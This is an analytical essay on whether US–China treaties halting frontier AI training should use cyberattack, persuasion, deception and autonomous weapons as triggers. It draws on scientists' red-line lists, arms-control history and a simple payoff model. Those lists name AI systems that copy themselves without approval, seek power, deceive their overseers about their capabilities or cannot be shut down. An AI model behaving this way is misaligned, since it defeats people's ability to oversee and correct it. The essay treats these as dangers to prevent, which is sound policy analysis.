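# Cyberattack, persuasion and battlefield autonomy as triggers for a US–China halt on AI training

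## What a capability-triggered halt is, and which capabilities scientists have listed

The United States and China lead in building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed several international agreements to limit the training of such models. Some would forbid any training run above a fixed size. Others would let training continue until a model shows a dangerous capability that the parties named in advance. An agreement of this second kind is a capability-triggered halt. Its trigger consists of the dangerous capability, the test for it, and the threshold at which training must stop.

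The first difficulty is choosing the triggers. Scientists have listed things no AI system should do, including cyberattacks and deception. But both governments want AI for espionage, influence and war, so a halt triggered when a model learns to hack would be triggered by a capability they both want. One response is to drop such items in the hope that Washington and Beijing will then sign. Others would keep them, or reword them to apply only to AI that has escaped human control and to non-state actors (criminals, terrorists and other groups that act for no government). A more pessimistic view is that a halt on frontier training would leave the military worse off to some degree whatever the triggers are. Hardly anyone has written about this choice. Most authors write about either treaties or red lines, meaning things an AI system must never do or never be able to do, and they seldom connect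 the two.

### How the halt would work

A capability-triggered halt is simple in principle. The parties choose a capability, agree on a test for it and set a threshold. A designated authority tests new models and announces when one crosses the threshold. Training then stops until an agreed condition is met.

The best worked example is the "conditional AI safety treaty" outlined in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which also reviews the proposals made since 2023. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a South China Morning Post opinion piece from the same campaign, explains the appeal of making the treaty conditional. Neither country wants to restrain itself alone, and nobody knows whether the dangerous models are two years away or ten. A conditional treaty addresses both problems because it binds both countries, but only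 once the danger is close.

Nobody can examine every model, so Scholefield and colleagues first select models by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and the chips that supply it are fairly easy to count because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. In the proposals the team reviewed, the threshold at which regulation begins ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The team leaves setting and regularly revising the threshold to the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. Crossing the threshold brings a model under scrutiny but does not by itself trigger a halt.

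The institutes would test any model above the line at intervals during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. They would have to be convinced that it poses no unacceptable risk "due to loss of control, other malfunction risks, or malicious use". Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct or stop it.

That is looser than a named capability. The treaty outline contains no list at all, and the institutes would have to write one. But Scholefield and colleagues count cyberattacks and fake content among the malicious uses they worry about, and the dangerous capabilities they mention as candidates for testing include cyber-offence, deception and persuasion. So the contested items come in by default. An earlier version was narrower. In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), an article for TIME, Barten's nonprofit,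 the Existential Risk Observatory, wanted signatories to halt once AI came too close to loss of control, and the article makes no mention of hacking or propaganda as grounds for stopping. Within a few months, then, the same campaign had produced one treaty that a military hacker could live with fairly easily and one that might shut down the models that hacker wants. (That reading is an inference. Neither text discusses the difference.)

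Setting the threshold is harder than designing the test. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes one way to set it, which is to mark a point where the behaviour is clearly acceptable and another where it clearly is not, then work through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. This works better for identifiable acts, such as an AI system copying itself without permission, than for "unduly" gaining influence, which may involve nothing more than writing a persuasive answer.

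The researcher Luca Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests with results too clear for policymakers to dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon with the model's help. Others would instead require developers to show that a model is safe. When the evidence is unclear, whether training continues depends on who has the burden of proof.

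The treaty would then require the institutes to declare that the threshold has been crossed, though Britain's institute has cautioned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025, China had no official national institute, but five Chinese institutions together did comparable work.

Once the institutes find a model's risk unacceptable, the governments must ensure that its development pauses. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply this to state and company projects, and to military and civilian models. They would check compliance by tracking chip shipments through customs and financial records, looking for data centres from a distance and sending inspectors. The pause covers only the model that failed, so a rival laboratory could carry on until its own model failed. Under Barten's broader 2024 version, each signatory would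 halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders". This is the full capability-triggered halt, in which one model's result stops the training of more powerful models generally.

The condition for resuming is the weakest part. The 2025 paper has no explicit one. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would let developers go ahead if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the article describes as the level society accepts for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites a reactor figure that is five times looser, the American regulator's goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of core damage. The gap hardly matters yet, because nobody knows how to calculate such a number for an AI model. According to the OECD site's article, developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross a given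 line. A halt with a condition like this could therefore last a long time, which a government would surely notice when deciding whether to sign.

At least one company has adopted a rule with most of these parts. Under an OpenAI policy quoted on the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in 2025, if a model reaches a "critical" level of skill at cyberattack, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The idea of stopping work over a cyber threshold is therefore not outlandish, though OpenAI can change its rule, and the rule binds no one else.

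### The five red lines of the Beijing statement

The list of capabilities that people most often have in mind comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. The second was held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (FAR.AI, 2024), the organisers' account, names the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those present. It also reports that senior Chinese officials met the scientists on the second day and were enthusiastic about the result. The organisers may overstate that enthusiasm, but the meeting shows that the list reached people in government.

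IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which the signatories described as a non-exhaustive list:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement. An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
2. Power seeking. An AI system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
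3. Assisting weapon development. An AI system must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks. An AI system must not be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. Deception. An AI system must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines.

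The fifth line concerns deception of overseers, not lying to the public. The list does not include persuasion, the power to change what people outside the developer believe or do. It also omits battlefield autonomy, the ability of a weapon or military system to select and attack targets without a human decision each time. The weapons line covers the design of weapons of mass destruction. Someone trying to make the Beijing list acceptable to the US and Chinese defence ministries would therefore be arguing about cyberattacks and perhaps deception, but not about drones or propaganda.

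For enforcement, the scientists wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements. An international audit would determine whether a country's rules met the common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, developers would have a duty to show this to national authorities.

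The signatories wanted to ban the development and deployment of any system that crosses one of the five lines. They did not propose that if one laboratory built such a system, everyone should stop training the next generation. Using the lines as triggers for a general training halt therefore goes beyond what the scientists proposed.

In April 2026, the group met in London to discuss cyberattacks and biological misuse. The English text of *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Tsinghua AIR, forecasts that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. It proposes setting cyber capability thresholds in a legal compact. A model that crossed one would be tested before release and, where warranted, released later. Even though the scientists thought the danger was imminent, they proposed delaying only the release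 of models, not their training.

### The Global Call and the Athens Roundtable

Two later efforts drew far more people. One is the Global Call, launched at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, which urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Its site lists more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The Call names no specific lines. Its organisers give examples in their FAQ but say the campaign endorses none of them. The examples for human uses include AI control of nuclear launch, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans and superhuman persuasion of large populations. Those for AI behaviour include the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately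 if they lose control of them.

At the Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in closed discussion groups. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sorts their proposals into domains: manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, AI control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and military escalation, and human rights. The organisers say the specific lines had notable support but not full consensus.

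| List | Cyberattack | Persuasion | Deception of overseers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 (unendorsed examples) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Future Society, Athens Roundtable, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cyberattack is the only one of the four on every list. The Global Call's organisers report that the same six domains, including offensive cyber capabilities and mass manipulation, came up independently at each of their workshops. This agreement deserves slightly less weight because the campaign convened the workshops itself, and The Future Society helps run both the campaign and the Roundtable. Still, the lists show no scientific consensus for dropping cyberattack as a trigger.

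The lists are less helpful on what should happen when a model crosses a line. In the Global Call's examples, the limits on persuasion and cyberattack apply to deployment or release, while the limits on development concern self-replication, improvement without permission and systems that nobody can switch off. Participants in the Athens discussions also focused on loss of control when they raised thresholds that might justify slowing AI development or "stopping development entirely". This is the closest any of the three lists comes to a capability-triggered halt, but the participants had not yet defined the thresholds. For autonomous weapons, they wanted a human to confirm each lethal engagement, which is a rule for armies and doesn't clearly indicate when a company should stop training a model.

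The participants also expected governments and companies to cite national security, and the need to beat China, as reasons for evading restrictions on loss of control. They thought any universal line in that area would first need coordination between the United States and China.

### The mutual-fear test

That worry suggests sorting the listed capabilities by whether both governments fear each one more than they want it for themselves. If both do, the capability can stay as a trigger, because each side gains from a halt that also binds the other. If either government wants it more than it fears it, that government has a reason to refuse the treaty or to cheat, so the capability comes off the list. "Mutual-fear test" is a label for this reasoning, not an official standard that either government has adopted. Trimming, or removing the capabilities that fail the test, reduces coverage, which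 is the share of dangerous developments that the remaining triggers would catch in time. It is also not always obvious whether a capability passes. Even help with biological and chemical weapons, which looks the most likely to pass, may not, because participants at the Athens Roundtable thought the strategic value of offensive capabilities gave states strong reasons not to hold back there.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

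The two governments have talked about AI, on and off, since 2024. None of the talks has produced a limit on training.

US and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite that agreement as proof that rivals can settle on a red line. The agreement does set a red line, but it restricts only one use of AI, and a laboratory could train a model of any size without violating it.

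Donald Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). AI came up during the visit, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). That summer, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Forum. MIRI, an American research institute that favours international coordination on AI, collected this and other Chinese statements in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

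Xi's return visit to Washington in late September 2026 produced the most concrete step. The summit closed without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that day in *Before the first AI crisis*, but late that night the White House released a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the American and Chinese texts. They match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government writes "AI".

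A channel for incidents is useful after something has gone wrong, but it does not oblige anyone to stop. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI again that month in Shenzhen and reportedly reached an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, not about training models.

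## The case for keeping only what both governments fear

People who want a shorter list of triggers can point to that record, since neither the nuclear statement nor the incident channel requires either government to give up anything it badly wants. The two governments might also sign a halt whose triggers required as little of them, and a treaty won't stop any training if they refuse to sign it.

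The best support for this view comes from the study of arms control, and the step from weapons to triggers is an inference.

### Why states give up some weapons and keep others

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth examine why some attempts to limit weapons, from antiquity to the present, have worked. They argue that a restriction has to be both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering it causes, its tendency to kill civilians or the disorder it might bring. To be feasible, a restriction needs a clear line, and states need the practical ability to stay behind it and some way of seeing whether others do. It also helps if few states have to agree, which favors a halt between the US and China,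 at least while they are the only two countries at the frontier of AI.

Whether states give up a weapon depends mostly on its military value. Nuclear weapons are less humane than gas, yet most states have stopped using gas in war while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it, but the German army probably lost little military value by doing so. The ban on permanently blinding lasers still lets armies dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they gave up little under that ban too.

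Most successful bans have been on weapons that weren't especially effective, but Scharre and Lamberth warn against treating this as a rule. Gas is useful in battle, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks that make it hard to see and breathe. States gave it up largely because they expected the other side to retaliate with it. If hacking frightens both governments in the same way, its usefulness alone won't rule out a ban.

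Two other lessons in the CNAS report more clearly favour trimming the list. First, complete prohibitions have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. "No gas" was simple enough to hold between powers that could retaliate, while limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities collapsed. So a negotiator might do better to drop hacking from the list than to keep it with many exceptions for intelligence agencies. Second, agreements build on earlier ones. The 1997 ban on landmines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions easier, and a short AI treaty might likewise make a broader one easier.

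In an occasional paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, ridicules the notion that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". It adds that Washington tends to overlook cheating in order to protect the agreement. The first complaint supports limiting a treaty to what both governments fear. The second applies to any treaty, though the parties have less reason to cheat on one that covers only capabilities they don't want.

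### How inspection gets in the way

Two rivals could save money by agreeing to the balance of power that an arms race would give them, but as Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is insufficient because a state with nothing to hide could let inspectors look wherever they liked. They argue that states refuse because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn which targets to attack.

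Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In the simplest version, where the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites, the first state keeps its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what a cheat could lose. S is the two states' total gain from the deal, all of which the watcher could offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses S if arming succeeds, which happens with probability λ in each period and which everyone then notices. It also loses S if the attempt has not yet succeeded but the watcher detects it, with probability τ. The right side is what the cheat could gain, which is the difference between its position once armed (W) and its position if the deal collapses (V), again weighted by λ, minus the cost of arming (k). δ discounts the future. A weapon that a state can build quickly, or that would greatly shift the balance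 of power, raises the right side and so requires better monitoring.

A state can improve the odds of detection by admitting inspectors, but they can also expose its secrets and weaknesses. In the 1990s, only inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that concealed his weapons programmes could have satisfied the United States about Iraq's weapons. The same office guarded Saddam, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly to hide their weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit large warships in those years, because spies could count them without inspections.

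Coe and Vaynman draw the comparison with computers themselves: warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because a warship is a large object that nobody mistakes for civilian equipment. AI may be harder still than their model implies. They assume that a newly armed state shows off its strength in order to bargain with it. A state with a new hacking model would usually prefer to keep quiet, and then the deal would rest on monitoring alone. (That extension is an inference.)

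### What Nixon gave up in 1969

The standard example of a state renouncing a weapon it did not much need is the US decision to give up biological weapons. Nixon (1969) announced it on 25 November 1969 in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, confining US biological research to defence without waiting for a Soviet promise. The United States kept its chemical weapons but pledged not to use lethal ones first. This is roughly how the mutual-fear test is supposed to work, with states giving up a less useful weapon and keeping a related one that is more useful.

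Calling germ weapons "less useful" needs some qualification, though. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a mass scale. The article presents it as plausible that defence planners feared hostile poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon was trying to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons weren't worth the effort. Because the United States already had nuclear weapons, germ weapons added little to its power, but they could have added a great deal to another country's.

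The Soviet Union, however, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it. Washington was right that it had little need for biological weapons itself, but it could not infer from this how much Moscow valued them. Anyone applying the test to AI has to judge both governments correctly, and at least one of them will be secretive about what it values.

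Even so, binding agreements cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, while cyber operations have only non-binding norms and confidence-building measures recommended by United Nations expert groups, as Dumbacher (2025) explains in *The Path of Most Resistance*. People who want to shorten the list of triggers would expect this difference. But Dumbacher divides technologies differently, into those that act physically and those that work through information, and puts highly advanced AI in the second group. If that division is right, the record counts against any binding limit on AI, and taking hacking off the list would not make the treaty achievable.

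### The test as arithmetic

None of these works states the mutual-fear test as a formula, but a simple formula shows what the test can and cannot do. For each government, let v be the value of holding a capability and r the harm it suffers if its rival holds that capability. Let h be the harm it suffers from accidents and non-state actors once either side has built the capability. If neither side builds it, each government's payoff is zero.

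The example below uses two capabilities: a model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers without permission, and its ability to break into well-defended networks on command. The numbers are invented and, for simplicity, the same for both governments.

| Outcome for one government | Formula | Self-copying (v = 1, r = 2, h = 10) | Network break-in (v = 8, r = 9, h = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
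| Both build it | v − r − h | −11 | −3 |
| This government alone builds it | v − h | −9 | +6 |
| The rival alone builds it | −r − h | −12 | −11 |

With self-copying, each government is 11 points better off under a halt than in a race, and one that secretly broke the halt would lose 9, so the halt needs very little policing. Each side still wants some reassurance that the other is complying, because if its rival goes ahead, the accidents will happen anyway and joining in becomes slightly better than abstaining (−11 against −12).

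Network break-in is a harder case. Both governments still gain from a mutual halt, since each scores zero if both stop and −3 if both carry on. But each does better by building the capability, whatever the other does. It scores 6 instead of zero if the rival stops, and −3 instead of −11 if the rival carries on. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would benefit from mutual restraint but each has a reason to abandon it.

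How much policing would it take? Suppose monitors catch a cheat with probability p, and the rival then drops the halt and builds the capability too. Cheating is worth v − h − pr on average, so it stops paying once

p > (v − h) / r

For network break-in, that comes to 6/9, so monitors would have to catch cheating at least two times in three. They would have to catch it more often if the rival needed a year to catch up, because the cheat would have a head start. For self-copying, the figure is negative, so the halt could hold without inspection. If the harm from a rival's hacking were 4 instead of 9, the figure would be 1.5, which no inspector can reach, and both governments would rather race than stop.

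So "fearing a capability more than wanting it" can mean two things. Both governments gain from a mutual halt whenever v is less than r + h, but they will keep to it without inspectors only if v is less than h. A treaty that can survive poor verification has to meet the stricter standard, which takes network break-in off the list even though both governments would have been better off leaving it on. The strongest case for trimming the list has to accept that loss in order to get a signature.

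The government that is less afraid determines how much monitors must catch. If one side's h for network break-in rose from 2 to 6, monitors would need to catch only two in nine of its attempts, but they would still need to catch two in three of the other side's. Nobody knows the true values of these numbers. Scharre and Lamberth observe that states may hold on to a new technology because its military worth is still unclear, and that they may not grasp its horrors until someone uses it.

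Some real agreements resemble the self-copying column. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer this as a case where the leader gained from its rival's safety. They also mention recent US–Chinese cooperation against money laundering through cryptocurrency, a danger that neither country can manage alone.

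The test identifies the easy cases, but agreements on the capabilities in the harder column may also be possible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, some deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is arming, however strong the temptation to cheat. Agreements fail because inspectors also pick up other military information. A capability that fails the test therefore needs better monitoring, which may not be available.

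Coe and Vaynman's model sets aside any state that does not want to arm, because it needs no deal. A treaty listing only unwanted capabilities might therefore forbid what neither government was going to do. This objection is weaker for AI than for missiles, which nobody builds by accident, because companies may develop AI capabilities that neither government wants. A company training a model to write software may find that it can also copy itself, and a company competing for customers may give little weight to harm that falls on everyone else. A trigger based on a capability both governments dislike could still stop something that was about to happen.

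The arithmetic also simplifies two points, one that favours a cyber trigger and one that counts against it. First, a halt restricts training, so inspectors would look at chips and data centres whichever capability had triggered it. That makes the invisibility of cyber weapons less of an obstacle. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting computing hardware, because software looks the same from outside and a state can change it as soon as the inspectors leave. Second, secrecy becomes a problem before any inspection, when a government has to admit that its own model has crossed the hacking threshold. Bucknall and colleagues note that testing models for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can expose national security secrets to a partner, and showing a rival how well a model breaks into networks presumably carries the same risk. They consider verification methods and shared protocols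 safer subjects for cooperation.

The other simplification makes the easy case look easier than it is. The formula includes only the value of the named capability, but a training halt also gives up everything else the next model would have done. A government might loathe self-copying and still refuse to halt training over it.

### The narrow proposals of 2026

Several writers argued in 2026 for starting small with China. None of the three proposals most relevant to trimming a list of halt triggers would remove any triggers, and each would limit something different.

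Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September as confidence-building measures. The Cold War superpowers used these voluntary arrangements to try to make each other's behaviour less opaque and avoid accidental escalation. Both governments see military advantages in AI but worry about where it could lead, especially in decisions about nuclear weapons. Talking lets them act on that worry without giving up the advantages, so it is much easier to agree on than any halt, even a narrower one.

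In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) come closer to proposing a list. They suggest that the dialogue begin with three technical risks: models that enable offensive cyber threats, models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use, and unreliable models whose mistakes could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these dangers and reduces them, but neither would restrain itself in return for a concession. The two sides might discuss red lines and limits on releasing models later, after a period of confidence-building.

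The two governments can discuss hacking if neither has to stop doing anything, so it need not be dropped from the list before they will talk. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase cannot deliver even the crisis mechanism proposed by the analyst Paul Triolo, with agreed red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations. They also reject a suggestion by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks should aim for some constraints on Chinese development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Their commentary therefore supports a modest agenda, but it gives little reason to expect that a shorter list would produce a binding halt.

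They make the same point in their reading of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi each thought human control was wise regardless of what the other did, and their officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. In the formula's terms, v was already below h on both sides. Such understandings are easy to reach because they require little of either government.

The proposal closest to a trigger is the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September summit. The paper proposed that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to "pace", or deliberately slow, the development of the most advanced models. The definition would be narrow at first and expand later. The paper took the phrase "genuine security threat" from a post by China's state broadcaster,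 which had demanded a distinction between real threats and "merely technological competition". With a test and a threshold, such a definition would effectively be a trigger.

The Center for American Progress bases its case on self-interest rather than trust. A rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party probably fears a rushed American model more than anything its own laboratories might produce. That would give Beijing a high h for loss of control, whatever it thinks about hacking. But the think tank does not propose leaving cyberattacks out of the definition, and it lists attacks that cripple critical infrastructure among the consequences of losing control, so even a narrow definition could include them.

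The American objection on record that month was different. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress reads this, optimistically, as a hint that Chinese cooperation could change the calculation. Bessent was objecting to what China would do during a pause, which is the problem in the network break-in column. Taking hacking off the list would answer his objection only if the shorter list also gave Washington reason to believe that China would pause too.

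## The case for keeping cyberattacks and deception on the list

Dropping the cyber trigger seems unwise unless a shorter list would clearly win over Washington or Beijing. Nobody has made the full case for keeping cyberattacks as a trigger for a training halt, but arms control offers precedents, and some of the people who draw up red lines have explained their choices.

Most of the argument is about cyberattack. Deception of overseers needs less defending, because a model that can mislead its own developers is a danger to whichever government owns it. This kind of deception should pass the mutual-fear test as long as negotiators don't confuse it with deceiving an enemy.

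### Treaties that limited weapons states wanted

The Cold War superpowers twice gave up missiles they had spent heavily on. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could keep two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site. In return, each could be more confident that its own missiles would get through, and so could deter an attack without building ever more of them. The two sides checked compliance mostly by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. This worked, but slowly, as the United States spotted an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk by satellite in 1983 and Moscow admitted the breach only in 1989. The treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller states such as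 North Korea.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. This removed both the American missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets within minutes and the Soviet missiles aimed at America's allies. Inspectors watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile and complaining that the treaty did not bind China.

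Moscow had at first refused both deals. When American leaders proposed limits on missile defence in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily defended it. When Ronald Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides scrap their intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet government rejected the idea and walked out of the talks two years later. Anyone who had dropped these weapons from the agenda because Moscow wanted them would have ruled out agreements that it eventually signed.

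The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers far more countries. Its members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons. They have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Most of that belonged to Russia and the United States, and each gained from the destruction of the other's. Members can also trade in some chemicals that the treaty denies to non-members. Inspectors verified the destruction and still visit ordinary chemical plants to check governments' declarations. The convention has held, despite Syria's use of chemical weapons after joining and a nerve-agent attack in England in 2018 that Britain blames on Russia. But it is weaker evidence that states will give up weapons they value, because by 1991 the United States was already promising to renounce even retaliation with chemical weapons once a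 treaty took effect.

Diplomats did something very close to trimming when they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. In the 1960s, they were discussing biological and chemical weapons together. Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately, because agreement on them looked easier, and the convention followed in 1972. Its members promised to keep negotiating over chemical weapons, but the chemical treaty did not open for signature until 1993. In the meantime, Iraq gassed Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. International law already prohibited using gas in war, but not stockpiling it. Trimming did produce a treaty, but with AI, a 21-year wait for the second one would probably make it pointless.

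An obvious objection is that these treaties limited things that satellites could see, inspectors could count or governments could declare. A model's skill at hacking is much harder to measure, since it comes with the ability to write ordinary software. Inspectors could still police the halt itself by counting chips, but the trigger depends on a government admitting what its model can do. The chemical convention is only a slightly useful precedent. Its inspections cover civilian factories, but a militarily useful amount of nerve agent takes tonnes of ingredients, while a model can be copied like any other file.

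Both missile treaties collapsed, but they lasted about 30 years each, and CNAS counts them as successes, "at least temporarily". A 30-year pause in frontier training would be a remarkable achievement, but a government could undo it much faster. After leaving the missile treaties, the United States still had to design and build the weapons. A government that quit a training halt could restart within days, unless the treaty had also made it dismantle its data centres. Third countries also gave Washington reasons to leave both missile treaties, and a halt between two countries would be vulnerable in the same way if a third caught up.

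Sean Watts, a legal scholar whose work CNAS reviews, argues that powerful countries often try to restrain weapons that might upset the balance of power, and rarely succeed. His argument, which was not about AI training, is discouraging, but the design of the halt suggests that a cyber trigger would take away less than a weapons ban does. Intelligence agencies would keep their human hackers and the models they already had, and lose only the next generation of models. Whether the agencies would accept that depends on how much better they expect those models to be.

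### Bans that began without the great powers

The cyber line might also be worth keeping even if the United States and China reject it at first, because other countries could adopt it without them. The Global Call's organisers cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as proof that middle powers and campaigners can create binding law without the largest militaries. More than 160 countries have joined that treaty, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026). The United States, Russia and China have joined neither it nor the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs.

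American conduct suggests that such a norm has some influence on countries outside the treaty. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. In 2014, Barack Obama's administration promised to follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump dropped that policy in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022, but Biden sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending mines there in 2024. The norm seems to have influenced Washington mostly when following it meant giving up little.

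Recently it has stopped restraining some members too. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, which Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) calls unprecedented. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) points out that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. All five countries border Russia and cited the growing military danger from it, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reports that Finland planned to start training conscripts with mines in 2026, and that Russia's refusal to join the treaty had given it a military edge over countries that joined.

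Human Rights Watch thinks the governments leaving the mine ban treaty mainly wanted to show that they would do everything possible to defend themselves, and that mines would add little to their defences. If so, five democracies would have abandoned a humanitarian rule for a weapon of modest value because a threatening neighbour had never accepted it, which is a bad sign for a cyber norm. Signatories of an appeal published on ReliefWeb fear that the bans on chemical and biological weapons could be next.

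The landmine model has a more basic problem when applied to a training halt. A mine ban without the United States still does some good, because every member that clears its fields protects its own farmers. But the United States and China do most frontier training, so a halt without them would stop very little of it. Even for ordinary weapons, Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar quoted by CNAS, doubts that a ban counts as successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out.

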